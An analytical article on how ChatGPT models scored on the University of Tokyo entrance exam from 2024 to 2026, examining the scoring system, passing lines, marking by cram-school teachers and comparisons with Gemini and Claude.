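# ChatGPT on the University of Tokyo entrance exam, 2024 to 2026: from a fail to the top score

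## The exam and how LifePrompt tests a model on it

The University of Tokyo, Japan's most prestigious university, admits most of its undergraduates through two exams: a national one in January and its own written one in late February. Since 2024, the Tokyo company LifePrompt has tested ChatGPT on both each year, using the newest model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* (Kyodo News) reports that GPT-4 failed in 2024 and o1 passed in 2025. In 2026, GPT-5.2 Thinking outscored the best human applicants. Scores rose fastest in mathematics for science applicants, where *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (Asia News Network, 2026) reports an increase from 38 points to a perfect 120 in a single year. Changes in the models, the test, or both could explain so fast a rise.

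A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers. Unlike GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking are reasoning models. Koshizuka (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Tokyo, lists o1 under the heading "reasoning-first LLM".

### How the university adds up the score

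The January exam is the Common Test, which machines mark. It ran on 17 and 18 January in 2026, and about 464,000 people sat it, by the count in Obunsha's *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), a publisher's review of the results. Applicants to Tokyo then sit the second-stage exam, which the university sets and marks itself. The university scales the Common Test result down to 110 points, adds the second-stage result, which is out of 440, and ranks applicants on a total out of 550. With C for the Common Test result and S for the second-stage result, the sum since 2025 has been:

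total = (110 × C ÷ 1,000) + S

The divisor was 900 until 2024. The Common Test added a 100-point informatics paper in 2025, but the university still scales the total to 110, so each Common Test point now counts for slightly less.

The written exam counts for most of the total score. One Common Test point adds only 0.11 of a point to the total, so an applicant needs about nine of them to make up for a single point lost on the written exam in February. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports LifePrompt's January results for the combination of subjects that applicants to one humanities track usually choose. ChatGPT scored 66 percent in 2024, 91 percent in 2025 and 97 percent in 2026, which scale to roughly 73, 100 and 107 points. The model therefore gained some 27 points from the Common Test between 2024 and 2025, a real help towards a pass, but only about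 7 more in 2026. Any larger gain between the 2025 and 2026 totals has to come from the written papers.

The university also uses the January Common Test to screen applicants. When a track draws too many, it drops those with the lowest scores before the second stage. In 2024 the lowest score to pass this screening for Humanities and Social Sciences III was 623 out of 900. ChatGPT's 66 percent corresponds to about 594, so a human with that score could not have taken the track's written exam. LifePrompt gave GPT-4 the written papers anyway.

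### The written papers

The University of Tokyo's admissions guide for 2024, *令和６(2024)年度 東京大学入学者募集要項*, lists the weights of the papers. All humanities applicants sit one set of papers and all natural sciences applicants another.

| Paper | Humanities and Social Sciences | Natural Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 120 points, 150 minutes | 80 points, 100 minutes |
| Mathematics | 80 points, 100 minutes | 120 points, 150 minutes |
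| Geography and history | 120 points, 150 minutes | none |
| Science | none | 120 points, 150 minutes |
| Foreign language | 120 points, 120 minutes | 120 points, 120 minutes |
| Total | 440 points | 440 points |

For the geography and history paper, applicants pick two subjects from Japanese history, world history and geography. For the science paper, they pick two from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science.

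These weights matter a good deal for a model with uneven abilities. Mathematics makes up 22 percent of the 550 points for a science applicant and under 15 percent for a humanities applicant. Improving from 38 to 120 in science mathematics adds 82 points, or 15 percent of the total available. Science applicants write no history essays at the second stage, so a model's weakness in them doesn't lower its science score. The two totals LifePrompt reports for each model therefore come from rather different exams, and the science exam leans towards subjects in which an answer is right or wrong.

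Even in those subjects, though, the answer has to come with an argument. In the guide, the university warns applicants that calculating a result is not enough in mathematics. They must also explain their reasoning in correct mathematical language so that another person can follow it. It advises them to practise writing solutions that are both logical and brief. An answer with the right result can still lose marks if it skips a step or asserts one that it should prove. This is the main difference between the Tokyo papers and most of the mathematics benchmarks on which AI companies report scores, where a program checks only the final answer.

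In the Japanese paper, applicants read modern prose, classical Japanese and classical Chinese, and usually answer in their own words. In history and geography, the university expects essays to explain how one development affected another, so a list of correct facts is not enough. Essays also have a maximum length, and markers took points off some of ChatGPT's 2026 answers for exceeding it, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. In science, applicants reason from principles to explain what happens in a physical or chemical set-up. The English paper has the most varied format, with a listening section and a machine-readable answer sheet for part of the paper.

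### Six tracks and one official table

Applicants to the University of Tokyo choose one of six tracks and settle on a department only after two years of general study. Humanities and Social Sciences I leads mainly to law, II to economics, and III to subjects such as literature, history and education. Natural Sciences I leads mainly to engineering and the physical sciences, and II to the life sciences, agriculture and pharmacy. Natural Sciences III leads mainly to medicine, has just under 100 places a year, and is the hardest to enter. Its applicants also attend an interview on a third day, which was 27 February in 2024. The interview doesn't count toward the 550 points, so a model can skip it and still get a comparable total, but a model that "passes" Natural Sciences III has done so on points alone.

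The three humanities tracks share the same papers, as do the three natural sciences tracks, so LifePrompt needs only two totals per model to compare it with the passing lines of all six. The tracks differ in how competitive they are. Each March the university publishes the highest, lowest and average totals of the people it has just admitted to each track, and the lowest is that track's passing line for the year. The figures below, rounded to one decimal place, come from the University of Tokyo's *令和７(2025)年度 一般選抜（前期日程）第１段階選抜合格者成績及び第２次学力試験合格者成績* (2025), which also includes the 2024 results.

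| Track | 2024: highest | 2024: passing line | 2024: average | 2025: highest | 2025: passing line | 2025: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and Social Sciences I | 441.6 | 331.0 | 357.9 | 438.5 | 336.3 | 359.7 |
| Humanities and Social Sciences II | 432.7 | 332.2 | 357.0 | 418.4 | 332.2 | 355.8 |
| Humanities and Social Sciences III | 426.2 | 331.1 | 353.2 | 420.0 | 321.9 | 344.1 |
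| Natural Sciences I | 446.7 | 326.2 | 355.6 | 444.1 | 321.0 | 348.9 |
| Natural Sciences II | 431.3 | 314.1 | 338.4 | 423.9 | 313.2 | 333.3 |
| Natural Sciences III | 464.2 | 380.5 | 404.0 | 473.1 | 368.7 | 395.3 |

In 2025 the passing lines in this table lay between 57 and 67 percent of the 550 points. The average admitted student in every track scored only 20 to 28 points above the line, a difference of a few good or bad answers on a written paper. Whether a model passes also depends on the track. A science total of 350 that year would have comfortably passed for Natural Sciences I and II but missed the line for Natural Sciences III by almost 19 points.

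The top human score also changes from year to year, because the papers vary in difficulty. The best total in Natural Sciences III was 464 in 2024, 473 in 2025 and, by Kyodo News's figures, 453 in 2026. A margin such as "50 points above the top human" therefore depends partly on how hard that year's papers were. Still, ChatGPT's 2026 scores of 503 in sciences and 452 in humanities would each have ranked first in any of the three years.

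The table gives only total scores because the university publishes no breakdown by subject. Nobody outside the university can check whether the top mathematics score among students admitted in 2026 was also 120, or how many points a typical admitted student gets for world history. Comparisons between ChatGPT and people are therefore reliable only for the whole exam. For single papers, ChatGPT's score is measured against the maximum mark.

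### LifePrompt and Kawaijuku

LifePrompt helps companies adopt AI. It builds software agents that do office work and converts clients' internal documents into a form the agents can use. Satoshi Endo founded it in 2023, two years after graduating in engineering from the University of Tokyo. The exam tests are a sideline and, fairly clearly, good publicity. Endo (2025), in *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力*, a slide deck for a meeting on education policy in Tokyo, explains that LifePrompt chose entrance exams because a great many Japanese people have taken them, so a score means something to them. On the same slide, he announces an age in which anyone can cheaply hire a brain of University of Tokyo standard. LifePrompt sells AI services, so it has an obvious interest in that message. But it could not influence the questions or the official table, and from 2025 at the latest, others marked the written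 answers.

Endo's slides also list the tests up to that point:

- July 2023: Common Test
- January 2024: Common Test
- March 2024: University of Tokyo exam
- January 2025: Common Test
- March 2025: University of Tokyo exam

The July 2023 run must have used an old paper, since the Common Test takes place in January. The later runs follow the exam calendar and use a new paper each time. This is a major advantage in a test of AI, because a model cannot have learned the answers to questions written after its training ended. But because the questions change each year, a difference between two years' scores reflects changes in both the model and the paper.

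The markers come from Kawaijuku, one of Japan's big chains of cram schools, which prepare pupils for entrance exams. Kawaijuku runs mock versions of the Tokyo exam, and its teachers are about as close in experience to the university's own examiners as outsiders can be. ChatGPT's total combines its result on the Common Test, which has an answer key, with Kawaijuku's estimate of the marks the university would have given. The university marked the human scripts behind its official table but has not marked any of ChatGPT's.

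This matters more when the margin is small. In 2026 ChatGPT beat the best science applicant by 50 points and the best humanities applicant by 18. Leniency alone could explain the science lead only if Kawaijuku's teachers had given ChatGPT about 50 extra points, more than a tenth of the 440 available in the second stage. An 18-point error in the humanities is much easier to imagine, because it could be spread over a Japanese paper, two sets of history or geography essays and an English composition.

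### The 2026 test, step by step

The 2026 test began with the Common Test in January. Nikkei and LifePrompt together gave GPT-5.2 Thinking, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and other models questions from 15 subjects, according to GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026), which relays Nikkei's report. No applicant takes that many subjects, so LifePrompt calculates a score comparable with a person's from those that applicants to a given track would normally choose. Kyodo News reported that LifePrompt blocked ChatGPT's access to search engines during this run so that the model had to answer from what it had learned in training.

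The written exam followed on 25 and 26 February. Nikkei, LifePrompt and Kawaijuku jointly tested three models on it: GPT-5.2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested the same models on the Kyoto University exam. LifePrompt turned the question papers into images and gave those to the models, which is closer to what an applicant faces than typed text. The models see a geometry figure, map or graph as a picture, so nobody has to describe it in words, which might give away what to look for. Using images also makes reading the page part of the test. *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, OpenAI's launch announcement, lists image perception among the things GPT-5.2 does better than earlier models, so some of its advantage on these papers may come from that and have little to do with mathematics or history.

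The English listening section can't be given to a model as an image. Kyodo News mentions only images in its description of the method, so it is unclear whether LifePrompt played the recording to the model, supplied a transcript or did something else.

The model then wrote its answers, again in a format slightly different from that of the exam hall. Some questions call for a drawing. Toshin, a rival cram school, ran its own test of AI models on the same Tokyo papers. Its *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026) describes a mathematics question that asked for a sketch in the plane. Claude worked out the formulas it needed but could not produce the sketch. Time limits hardly affect these systems. In Toshin's test, the models finished each history paper in a minute or two and mathematics in under 20 minutes, while science applicants have two and a half hours for mathematics.

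Kawaijuku's teachers marked the written answers. Some of them had also marked the model's answers in 2025, so their comparison carries more weight than one between two separate panels would. According to Asia Business Daily, they found the written arguments much better than the year before. Since they could make that comparison, they evidently knew, at least by the end, that the answers came from an AI. The published accounts do not mention any attempt to hide this by mixing the model's answers with those of human pupils.

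LifePrompt then added the scaled Common Test result to Kawaijuku's marks to get one total for the humanities papers and one for the science papers, each out of 550. It compared both with the highest totals in the university's table for 2026 and published the results on 27 April (Sankei, 2026).

### What is public about each year

The 2026 procedure is the best documented of the three. For the earlier tests, the press coverage and Endo's slides show little more than which model was tested and, for 2025, who marked the answers.

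| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Form of input, second stage | not stated | not stated | images of the question papers |
| Web access, Common Test | not stated | not stated | search engines blocked |
| Web access, second stage | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Markers of written answers | not stated | Kawaijuku teachers | Kawaijuku teachers, some of them the same as in 2025 |
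| Number of attempts | not stated | not stated | not stated |

The most awkward gap is the row on web access at the second stage. Kyodo News mentioned the block on search engines in its January story about the Common Test, right after noting that LifePrompt had run such tests since 2024, so the block may well go back further. Its April story on the Tokyo and Kyoto exams doesn't mention a block, and neither do the accounts from Asia Business Daily and Asia News Network. LifePrompt very probably kept the same rule for both stages, since it had little reason to restore web access for the second, but this is a guess. The gap matters more because the date of the run isn't public. Cram schools post worked solutions to the Tokyo papers within a day or so of the exam, and LifePrompt made its announcement two months later, so a model with a search tool could have found solutions to copy at any point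 after the first few days. Toshin mostly ruled this out by running its models on the exam days, 25 and 26 February, and stating those dates in its press release, along with the month each model came out. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, before either exam, so the version released that month cannot have been trained on the questions.

The number of attempts is a less obvious problem, because a language model gives somewhat different answers each time it receives the same question. If LifePrompt ran each paper once and sent the result to Kawaijuku, the model had one try, like an applicant. If it ran a paper several times and someone chose the best script, the total would be inflated, and by more in mathematics, where one lucky approach can turn a blank into full marks, than in an essay. The coverage gives no sign that anyone did this. The comparison between years depends on whether LifePrompt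 followed the same procedure each time, and the public record has little about this for any of the three years.

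## The 2024 fail and the 2025 pass

Little is public about the 2024 test except that GPT-4 failed it. The 2026 coverage, including Kyodo News's, gives neither the model's total score nor its marks in any written subject.

The official passing lines limit how high the missing totals can have been. The lowest lines in 2024 were 314.14 for a science track (Natural Sciences II) and 331.02 for a humanities track (Humanities and Social Sciences I). The line for Natural Sciences III was 380.48, 66 points above the line for Natural Sciences II. GPT-4 failed every track, so it scored below all of these. It had about 73 points from the Common Test, assuming that its 66 percent on humanities applicants' subjects also applies to the sciences. It must therefore have scored fewer than 242 of the 440 second-stage points on the science papers (55 percent) and fewer than 259 on the humanities papers (59 percent),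 possibly far fewer.

GPT-4's January result was already poor compared with those of human applicants. According to the University of Tokyo, applicants to Humanities and Social Sciences I averaged 724 out of 900 on the 2024 Common Test, about 130 more than GPT-4. The university did not screen applicants to that track or to Humanities and Social Sciences II in 2024, so a person with GPT-4's score could have taken the written exam for either. In Humanities and Social Sciences I, that person would have started the exam 16 points behind the average applicant on the 550-point scale. This was a serious handicap, because the average student admitted to the track that year finished only 27 points above the passing line.

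### o1 in 2025

In 2025 Nikkei joined LifePrompt and Kawaijuku in giving that year's exam to two models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released openly in January. Nikkei published the results on 6 April 2025. *AIの最新動向とエコシステムの展開* (2025), a slide deck on recent developments in AI by Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, gives the totals from Nikkei's article as 374 out of 550 for o1 and 369 for R1. It lists both as passes against the passing line for Natural Sciences III, 368.67.

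The table compares o1's total with the passing lines for all three science tracks. Its last two columns show how many points an applicant with o1's mathematics score, 38 out of 120, needed from the rest of the exam.

| Track | Passing line, 2025 | o1's margin above it | Needed outside mathematics | As a share of the other 430 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Sciences I | 321.00 | 53.0 | 283.00 | 66% |
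| Natural Sciences II | 313.15 | 60.9 | 275.15 | 64% |
| Natural Sciences III | 368.67 | 5.3 | 330.67 | 77% |

The pass in Natural Sciences III, which made Nikkei's headline, is the least secure of the three. o1 passed by 5.3 points, or 1.2 percent of the marks available on the written papers. Two experienced teachers could easily differ by that much over a set of Japanese answers and an English composition, so the university's own examiners might have failed it. The passes in Natural Sciences I and II are much more secure, because o1 would have failed only if Kawaijuku's teachers had given it more than 50 points too many. o1 scored 25 points more than the average student admitted to Natural Sciences I, but 21 points less than the average for Natural Sciences III and 99 less than that track's best student.

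The passing line for Natural Sciences III had dropped by almost 12 points since 2024, and a total of 374 would have missed the 2024 line by six points. But o1 probably did not benefit from an easy year. The average total of admitted students fell by 5 to 9 points in each science track, even though Common Test averages rose among people who passed the first screening. The most likely reason is that the written science papers were harder in 2025, at least for people, which would have lowered both scores and the passing line.

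R1 passed by an even smaller margin, a third of a point, and its exact score could be just below the pass mark if Nikkei rounded the total to a whole number. The result is more useful as a check on o1's. Reasoning models from two companies finished within five points of each other on the same papers, so the level o1 reached in 2025 was not unique to OpenAI. Toshin left DeepSeek's model out of its 2026 test partly because of a disappointing score in a preliminary trial in 2025, though it does not specify the version or the papers. Matsuo's deck also shows R1 solving a mathematics question from the 2024 Tokyo exam. This is weaker evidence than the test, because the question had been public for almost a year when R1 came out and its training data could have included a solution.

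It is unclear whether o1 would also have passed for the humanities tracks. Matsuo's slide gives no humanities total for either model, and Kyodo News reported that o1 passed but did not name the tracks. The passing scores for the humanities tracks were between 322 and 336, well below the 374 o1 scored in the sciences, but the humanities papers include the history and geography essays.

### Passing with 38 out of 120 in mathematics

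The 2026 coverage gives o1's mark for only one written paper, science mathematics, in which it scored 38 out of 120, or 32 percent, in 2025. According to Asia Business Daily, the model scored low because its written explanations contained mistakes and left too much out.

A mathematics score as low as 38 is compatible with a pass in Natural Sciences III, the country's most competitive science track. Subtracting 38 from the total of 374 leaves 336 points from everything else, which is 78 percent of the 430 available. The table puts the requirement for Natural Sciences III at 77 percent. The 38 and the 374 come from different newspapers a year apart, but they are consistent with each other.

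Of the 336 points, about 100 would come from the Common Test, where o1 scored 91 percent, again assuming that a science applicant's subjects would have given a similar result. That leaves about 236 of the 320 points for written Japanese, English and science, or 74 percent, compared with under a third of the marks in mathematics. If the true Common Test figure were five percentage points higher or lower, the 74 percent estimate would change by less than two percentage points.

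o1 scored 336 points on the rest of the exam, enough to enter Natural Sciences I or II even with a zero in mathematics. For Natural Sciences III it needed 33 points in mathematics and scored 38. Full marks in mathematics would have raised its total to 456, higher than the best student admitted to Natural Sciences I or II that year and 17 points below the best in Natural Sciences III. Mathematics therefore accounts for most of the gap between o1's narrow pass and the top of the 2025 results.

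### Conflicting accounts of 2025

One statement in the press contradicts the 2025 pass. In April 2026, Asia News Network, in an article from the Yomiuri Shimbun, quoted a LifePrompt official as saying, "Last year, ChatGPT did not even reach within the range of passing". Taken literally, this means that o1 failed in 2025. Kyodo News, covering the same announcement, reported that o1 first cleared the passing line in 2025.

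Kyodo News is almost certainly right. In the same sentence, the official says ChatGPT needed "only two years" to reach the top score. GPT-4 failed the 2024 exam, two years before the 2026 exam. Counting from a fail in 2025 would give one year. The slip may have happened in translation, since the Japanese for "the year before last" (一昨年) is the word for "last year" (昨年) with one more character in front. But this is a guess, and the official may have misspoken.

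The totals are better evidence than the wording. Matsuo's slides date from 17 April 2025, less than two weeks after Nikkei's article and a year before the quotation, so nobody wrote them with the 2026 result in mind. The slides repeat what Nikkei, LifePrompt and Kawaijuku had found, so they are not a second marking of the papers, but they show that LifePrompt's own partners were reporting a pass at the time. Endo's October 2025 line about cheap University of Tokyo brains would also have been an odd boast if his latest test had ended in a fail.

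The official's phrase "did not even reach within the range" is plainly wrong for two of the three science tracks. It is also a strange description of o1's total in the third, Natural Sciences III, which was at the pass line even if a reader doubts the five-point pass. The remark might be true of the humanities tracks, for which o1's total is missing, or of the mathematics paper alone, but neither reading explains the "two years".

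### The Common Test scores

Unlike the written papers, the January exam has comparable scores for all three years. Kyodo News reported them as 66, 91 and 97 percent. The education news site ReseMom reported the 2025 result at the time as over 90 percent, up 24.4 percentage points in a year, which agrees with Kyodo's rounded figures.

An easier exam could have produced part of the rise between 2024 and 2025, particularly as the Common Test gained its informatics paper in 2025. The university's table allows a rough check, as it gives the average Common Test result of applicants who passed the first screening. In the four tracks that had a screening in both years (Humanities and Social Sciences III and the three in Natural Sciences), this average rose by between 1 and 3.4 percentage points, and stricter screening may account for some of that. ChatGPT's score rose by 25 points, so an easier exam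 can explain only a small part of its gain.

The model went from scoring well below the typical applicant in 2024 to somewhat above in 2025. Its 2025 score of 91 percent equals 910 out of 1,000. Applicants who passed the screening for Humanities and Social Sciences I that year averaged 861, and the highest score among them was 979.

Kawaijuku estimates the January score that gives an applicant an even chance of admission. For 2026 it put the figure for Humanities and Social Sciences I at 89 percent, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026). ChatGPT scored 97 percent, but a lead of eight percentage points in January is worth only about nine points in the final total of 550.

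ChatGPT also got its first perfect scores in the January 2026 run, in nine of the 15 subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economics. So o1 apparently had none a year earlier, when it scored 91 percent. The overall score rate across the 15 subjects was 97 percent, the same as for the Humanities and Social Sciences I combination. If every subject counts equally, the other six averaged between 91 and 94 percent. The lowest score was 90 percent, in Japanese.

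IntelliNews takes the Japanese result as a sign that the model still had trouble organising and synthesising complex written material, and credits the gains in quantitative subjects to faster processing and better reading comprehension. Better reading is plausible, since Common Test questions are long and wordy even in mathematics. Speed is a poor explanation, because answering faster doesn't make a model more accurate. A score of 90 percent in the weakest subject is little evidence for any diagnosis, since the lost marks on a machine-marked paper could come from a handful of questions.

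Most of the two-year rise came with o1 in 2025, but percentage points somewhat exaggerate the difference between the two steps, since a model at 91 percent can rise by only nine more. The steps look more even when measured by marks lost, which fell from 34 percent to 9, a cut of about three-quarters, and then to 3, a cut of two-thirds. The 2026 model was a real improvement on o1 in January too, but there were few marks left to gain.

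Scores in written mathematics rose later than scores on the Common Test. GPT-4's mark on the 2024 mathematics paper is not public, so it is unclear how much o1 improved on it when it scored 38 in 2025. The 2026 score was 82 points higher. Even if GPT-4 scored zero, more than two-thirds of the rise came in 2026, a year after most of the rise on the Common Test. In early 2025, o1 could answer nine-tenths of the machine-marked Common Test but lost two-thirds of the marks in written mathematics, where a person read its working.

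## The 2026 scores, subject by subject

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550 in the sciences and 452 in the humanities, according to results LifePrompt announced on 27 April 2026. Kyodo News reports that the highest human scores were 453 in the sciences, by a student admitted to Natural Sciences III, and 434 in the humanities, by a student admitted to Humanities and Social Sciences III.

GPT-5.2 Thinking's science total was 129 points higher than o1's 374 the year before. Mathematics contributed 82 of those points and the Common Test about 7. The remaining 40 or so came from written Japanese, English and science, which together are worth 320 points. o1 lost about 84 points in those subjects and GPT-5.2 Thinking lost about 44, so scores improved a good deal outside mathematics too. o1's humanities total is not public, so the humanities totals can't be compared.

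### The claim to have beaten every admitted student

LifePrompt's claim covers all six tracks, but the press reported the best human score for only two of them. *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026), Sankei Human Learning's text for English learners based on an article from the news site Japan Forward, includes a Japanese version that gives 434 as the highest total across all humanities tracks and 453 as the highest across all science tracks. Nobody admitted to the other four tracks can therefore have scored above the total for their group. According to Asia Business Daily, Nikkei also reported that the model beat the top score in every track.

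The 2026 passing lines appear in AcademicJobs' *2026 Japan University Entrance Qualified Numbers Update* (2026), an article on a recruitment site for universities. The table compares them with the official 2025 lines and with ChatGPT's totals.

| Track | Passing line, 2026 | Change from 2025 | ChatGPT's total | Margin above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and Social Sciences I | 325.0 | −11.3 | 452 | 127 |
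| Humanities and Social Sciences II | 330.5 | −1.8 | 452 | 122 |
| Humanities and Social Sciences III | 316.3 | −5.6 | 452 | 136 |
| Natural Sciences I | 303.4 | −17.6 | 503 | 200 |
| Natural Sciences II | 305.0 | −8.2 | 503 | 198 |
| Natural Sciences III | 346.1 | −22.6 | 503 | 157 |

AcademicJobs is a weak source. *Breaking Down UTokyo's 2026 General Selection Announcement* (2026), a second article on the site, contains a stray "Wait, precise:" mid-sentence, which suggests that a language model wrote it. It also says the Natural Sciences I line fell by 9.76 points, but subtracting the site's own 2026 figure from the University of Tokyo's 2025 line gives 17.61. The falls it gives for three other tracks match the official 2025 lines, so its 2026 lines are probably right. An error of ten points in any of them would not matter for a model that scored more than 120 points above them all.

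The same article puts the best total in Natural Sciences III at 453.60. If ChatGPT's 503 is exact, its lead was 49.4 points, slightly less than the 50 in the headlines.

The passing line fell in every track, most of all in Natural Sciences III, most likely because the papers were harder. Sankei Human Learning says the year's mathematics questions were widely considered difficult, and Toshin found the science mathematics paper harder than in recent years. So the model's total rose by 129 points in a year when the papers probably became harder for people. o1's score of 374 beat the 2025 line for Natural Sciences III by only five points, but would have beaten the 2026 line by 28.

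On the Kyoto University exam, GPT-5.2 Thinking also outscored the best admitted students in law, by 771 points to 734, and in medicine, by 1,176 to 1,098.

### Marks in each paper

Several news reports give LifePrompt's marks for individual subjects, but some marks are missing. The table collects the available marks for the University of Tokyo papers. Each science, and each history or geography subject, counts for half of a 120-point paper.

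| Subject | Points available | Reported result | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, sciences | 120 | full marks | 120 |
| Mathematics, humanities | 80 | full marks | 80 |
| English | 120 | about 90% | about 108 |
| Physics | 60 | over 90% | more than 54 |
| Chemistry | 60 | over 90% | more than 54 |
| World History | 60 | 25% | 15, if the rate covers the whole subject |
| Japanese history | 60 | weak, no figure | unknown |
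| Japanese | 80 (sciences), 120 (humanities) | weak, no figure | unknown |

Subtracting the other scores from the science total gives a rough score for Japanese. Without the 107 or so points from the Common Test, the total of 503 leaves 396 for the written papers. Mathematics accounts for 120 of these and English for about 108, which leaves 168 for science and Japanese. If LifePrompt counted physics and chemistry as the two sciences, the model scored between 108 and 120 points on them, which leaves 48 to 60 of the 80 points for Japanese, or 60 to 75 percent. Because the English score is approximate, this range could be off by two or three points. Even so, the model clearly did worse on the written Japanese paper than on the machine-marked one in January, where it scored 90 percent.

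The humanities total is harder to break down by subject. About 345 of the 452 points came from the written papers, including 80 from mathematics and 108 from English. That leaves about 157 of the 240 points available on the Japanese, history and geography papers, or 66 percent. The model lost 98 points on the whole humanities exam, about 83 of them on these papers.

The World History score is the odd one. If ChatGPT scored 15 of 60 in it, and LifePrompt counted that score in the total, the model earned 142 of the 180 points for Japanese and its other history or geography subject. If it did about as well on the humanities Japanese paper as on the science one, it earned 72 to 90 points there and needed at least 52 of 60, or 87 percent, in the other subject. That is hard to believe for Japanese history, since Nikkei reported that the model struggled with history in general, but possible for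 geography, for which no score is public.

The 25 percent score may also cover only part of the World History paper. Asia Business Daily reports it as the score rate for the subject, while Kyodo News reports it for essay-style questions "in subjects like World History". If Kyodo is right, the model could have scored higher on shorter questions, which would make the humanities total easier to explain. The published accounts don't name the two subjects that LifePrompt counted, so the total can't be used to check which report is right. Either way, 25 percent is the lowest score reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking on the exam. Kawaijuku's markers attributed it to weak logical connections between facts that the model had learned.

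### Gemini and Claude on the same papers

Headlines called ChatGPT the top scorer because it beat the human applicants. Among the AI models, it did not come first in every paper, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a higher humanities total, although Asia Business Daily doesn't give the margin.

| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences, out of 550 | 503 | 496 | above 346 |
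| Humanities, out of 550 | 452 | above 452 | above 330 |
| Physics | over 90% | no figure | full marks |
| World History | 25% | 80% | no figure |
| Japanese history | no figure | 70% | highest of the three |

In the sciences, Gemini finished seven points behind ChatGPT and more than 40 ahead of the best human. Seven points is under 2 percent of the marks for the written papers, and a second panel of markers might easily have reversed the order. The gap was much clearer in World History, where Gemini scored 80 percent and ChatGPT only 25 percent. If both figures cover the whole subject, that gap was worth 33 points, nearly twice ChatGPT's lead over the best humanities applicant. Gemini had the same questions and markers, so ChatGPT's low score was not due to a general limit of language models in early 2026.

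Claude Opus 4.5 cleared the passing line in every track. Its totals are not public, so the table uses the highest passing line in each group of tracks as a lower limit. Nikkei named only OpenAI's and Google's models as beating the best applicant to Natural Sciences III, so Claude's science total was presumably below 454. It still had the best mark on the Japanese history exam and full marks in physics, where ChatGPT lost a few points.

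The models' scores differed less in mathematics. ChatGPT got full marks on all four of the two universities' mathematics papers. Gemini got full marks on three, so it must have had a perfect score on at least one of the two Tokyo papers.

LifePrompt's comparison between companies set OpenAI's current model against its rivals' previous ones. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro before the exam, while GPT-5.2, released in December, was still OpenAI's latest. Asia Business Daily's description of the three models as the most advanced each company offered was therefore out of date for two of them.

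### Toshin's test on the exam days

The cram school Toshin used the newer versions in its own test, giving the second-stage papers to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as soon as each day's exam ended. Nagase, the company behind Toshin, published the results on 3 March 2026, eight weeks before LifePrompt's announcement.

Toshin typed out the questions and supplied only the figures and tables as images. This made the task a little easier than in LifePrompt's test, where the models also had to read the text from an image. Some questions limit the answer by lines on the answer sheet rather than characters. For these, Toshin counted 30 characters to a line and told the models the resulting limit. This may have helped, since Kawaijuku took marks off some of ChatGPT's answers in LifePrompt's test for being too long.

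Toshin also says in the release that the models worked without "prior learning" (事前学習). This presumably means that it gave them no past papers or worked examples, since every language model has learned from text before anyone uses it. Toshin does not specify whether it used the Thinking version of GPT-5.2, as LifePrompt did. This could matter a lot for mathematics, where a model gains most from working at length before it answers.

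Toshin's teaching staff marked the answers. On the day of the exam, they wrote model solutions, decided how many points each part was worth and drew up marking criteria, including partial credit. They had no connection with Kawaijuku's panel, so their marks are a useful second opinion. Like LifePrompt, Nagase has something to sell, and much of its press release promotes AI-based courses and marking software. But it does not depend on any one AI company's model and had no obvious reason to favour Claude over ChatGPT.

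All three models scored at least 80 percent on both the humanities and the science papers. Claude came first in both, Gemini second and GPT-5.2 third. Claude's best result was just under 90 percent. Toshin published no other totals, so GPT-5.2's two scores can only be placed between 80 and 90 percent.

Even the bottom of that range was enough to pass. Eighty percent of the 440 second-stage points is 352, which is already above the 2026 passing line for Natural Sciences III without counting the Common Test.

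All three models got full marks in humanities mathematics, the only subject in which Toshin reported any full marks. It gave no scores for science mathematics. Its markers were impressed that the models could now write out their reasoning correctly as well as reach the answer, but found that they struggled with questions that required reading a figure. The question whose sketch Claude could not draw was almost certainly on the science paper, since Claude got full marks in humanities mathematics.

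This raises a small doubt about LifePrompt's 120 out of 120. GPT-5.2 Thinking must either have produced an acceptable drawing or described the region in words or formulas well enough for Kawaijuku to give full marks. The public accounts of LifePrompt's test don't specify which. The university's examiners might have deducted a few points for a missing sketch, but that would hardly change the 82-point rise.

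In Japanese history, Toshin found that the models tended to summarise the documents printed in the question, when the examiners wanted an answer in the vocabulary of the subject. Like Kawaijuku's markers in world history, Toshin found too little historical explanation in the answers. Toshin gave no score for either Japanese or world history.

### How far the two tests agree

Toshin's percentages cover only the second stage, while LifePrompt's totals include the Common Test. To compare them, the Common Test points have to come off first:

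estimated second-stage score rate = (total − 110 × Common Test score rate) ÷ 440

ChatGPT's 97 percent on the Common Test is for the usual humanities combination of subjects, so the humanities estimate is fairly reliable. The science estimate assumes that ChatGPT would also have scored 97 percent on a science applicant's subjects. If its true score on those were anywhere from 92 to 100 percent, the second-stage estimate would change by little more than one percentage point.

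| GPT-5.2 | LifePrompt's total | Second-stage points (estimate) | Second-stage score rate (estimate) | Toshin's score rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences | 503 | 396 | 90% | at least 80%, below 90% |
| Humanities | 452 | 345 | 78% | at least 80%, below 90% |

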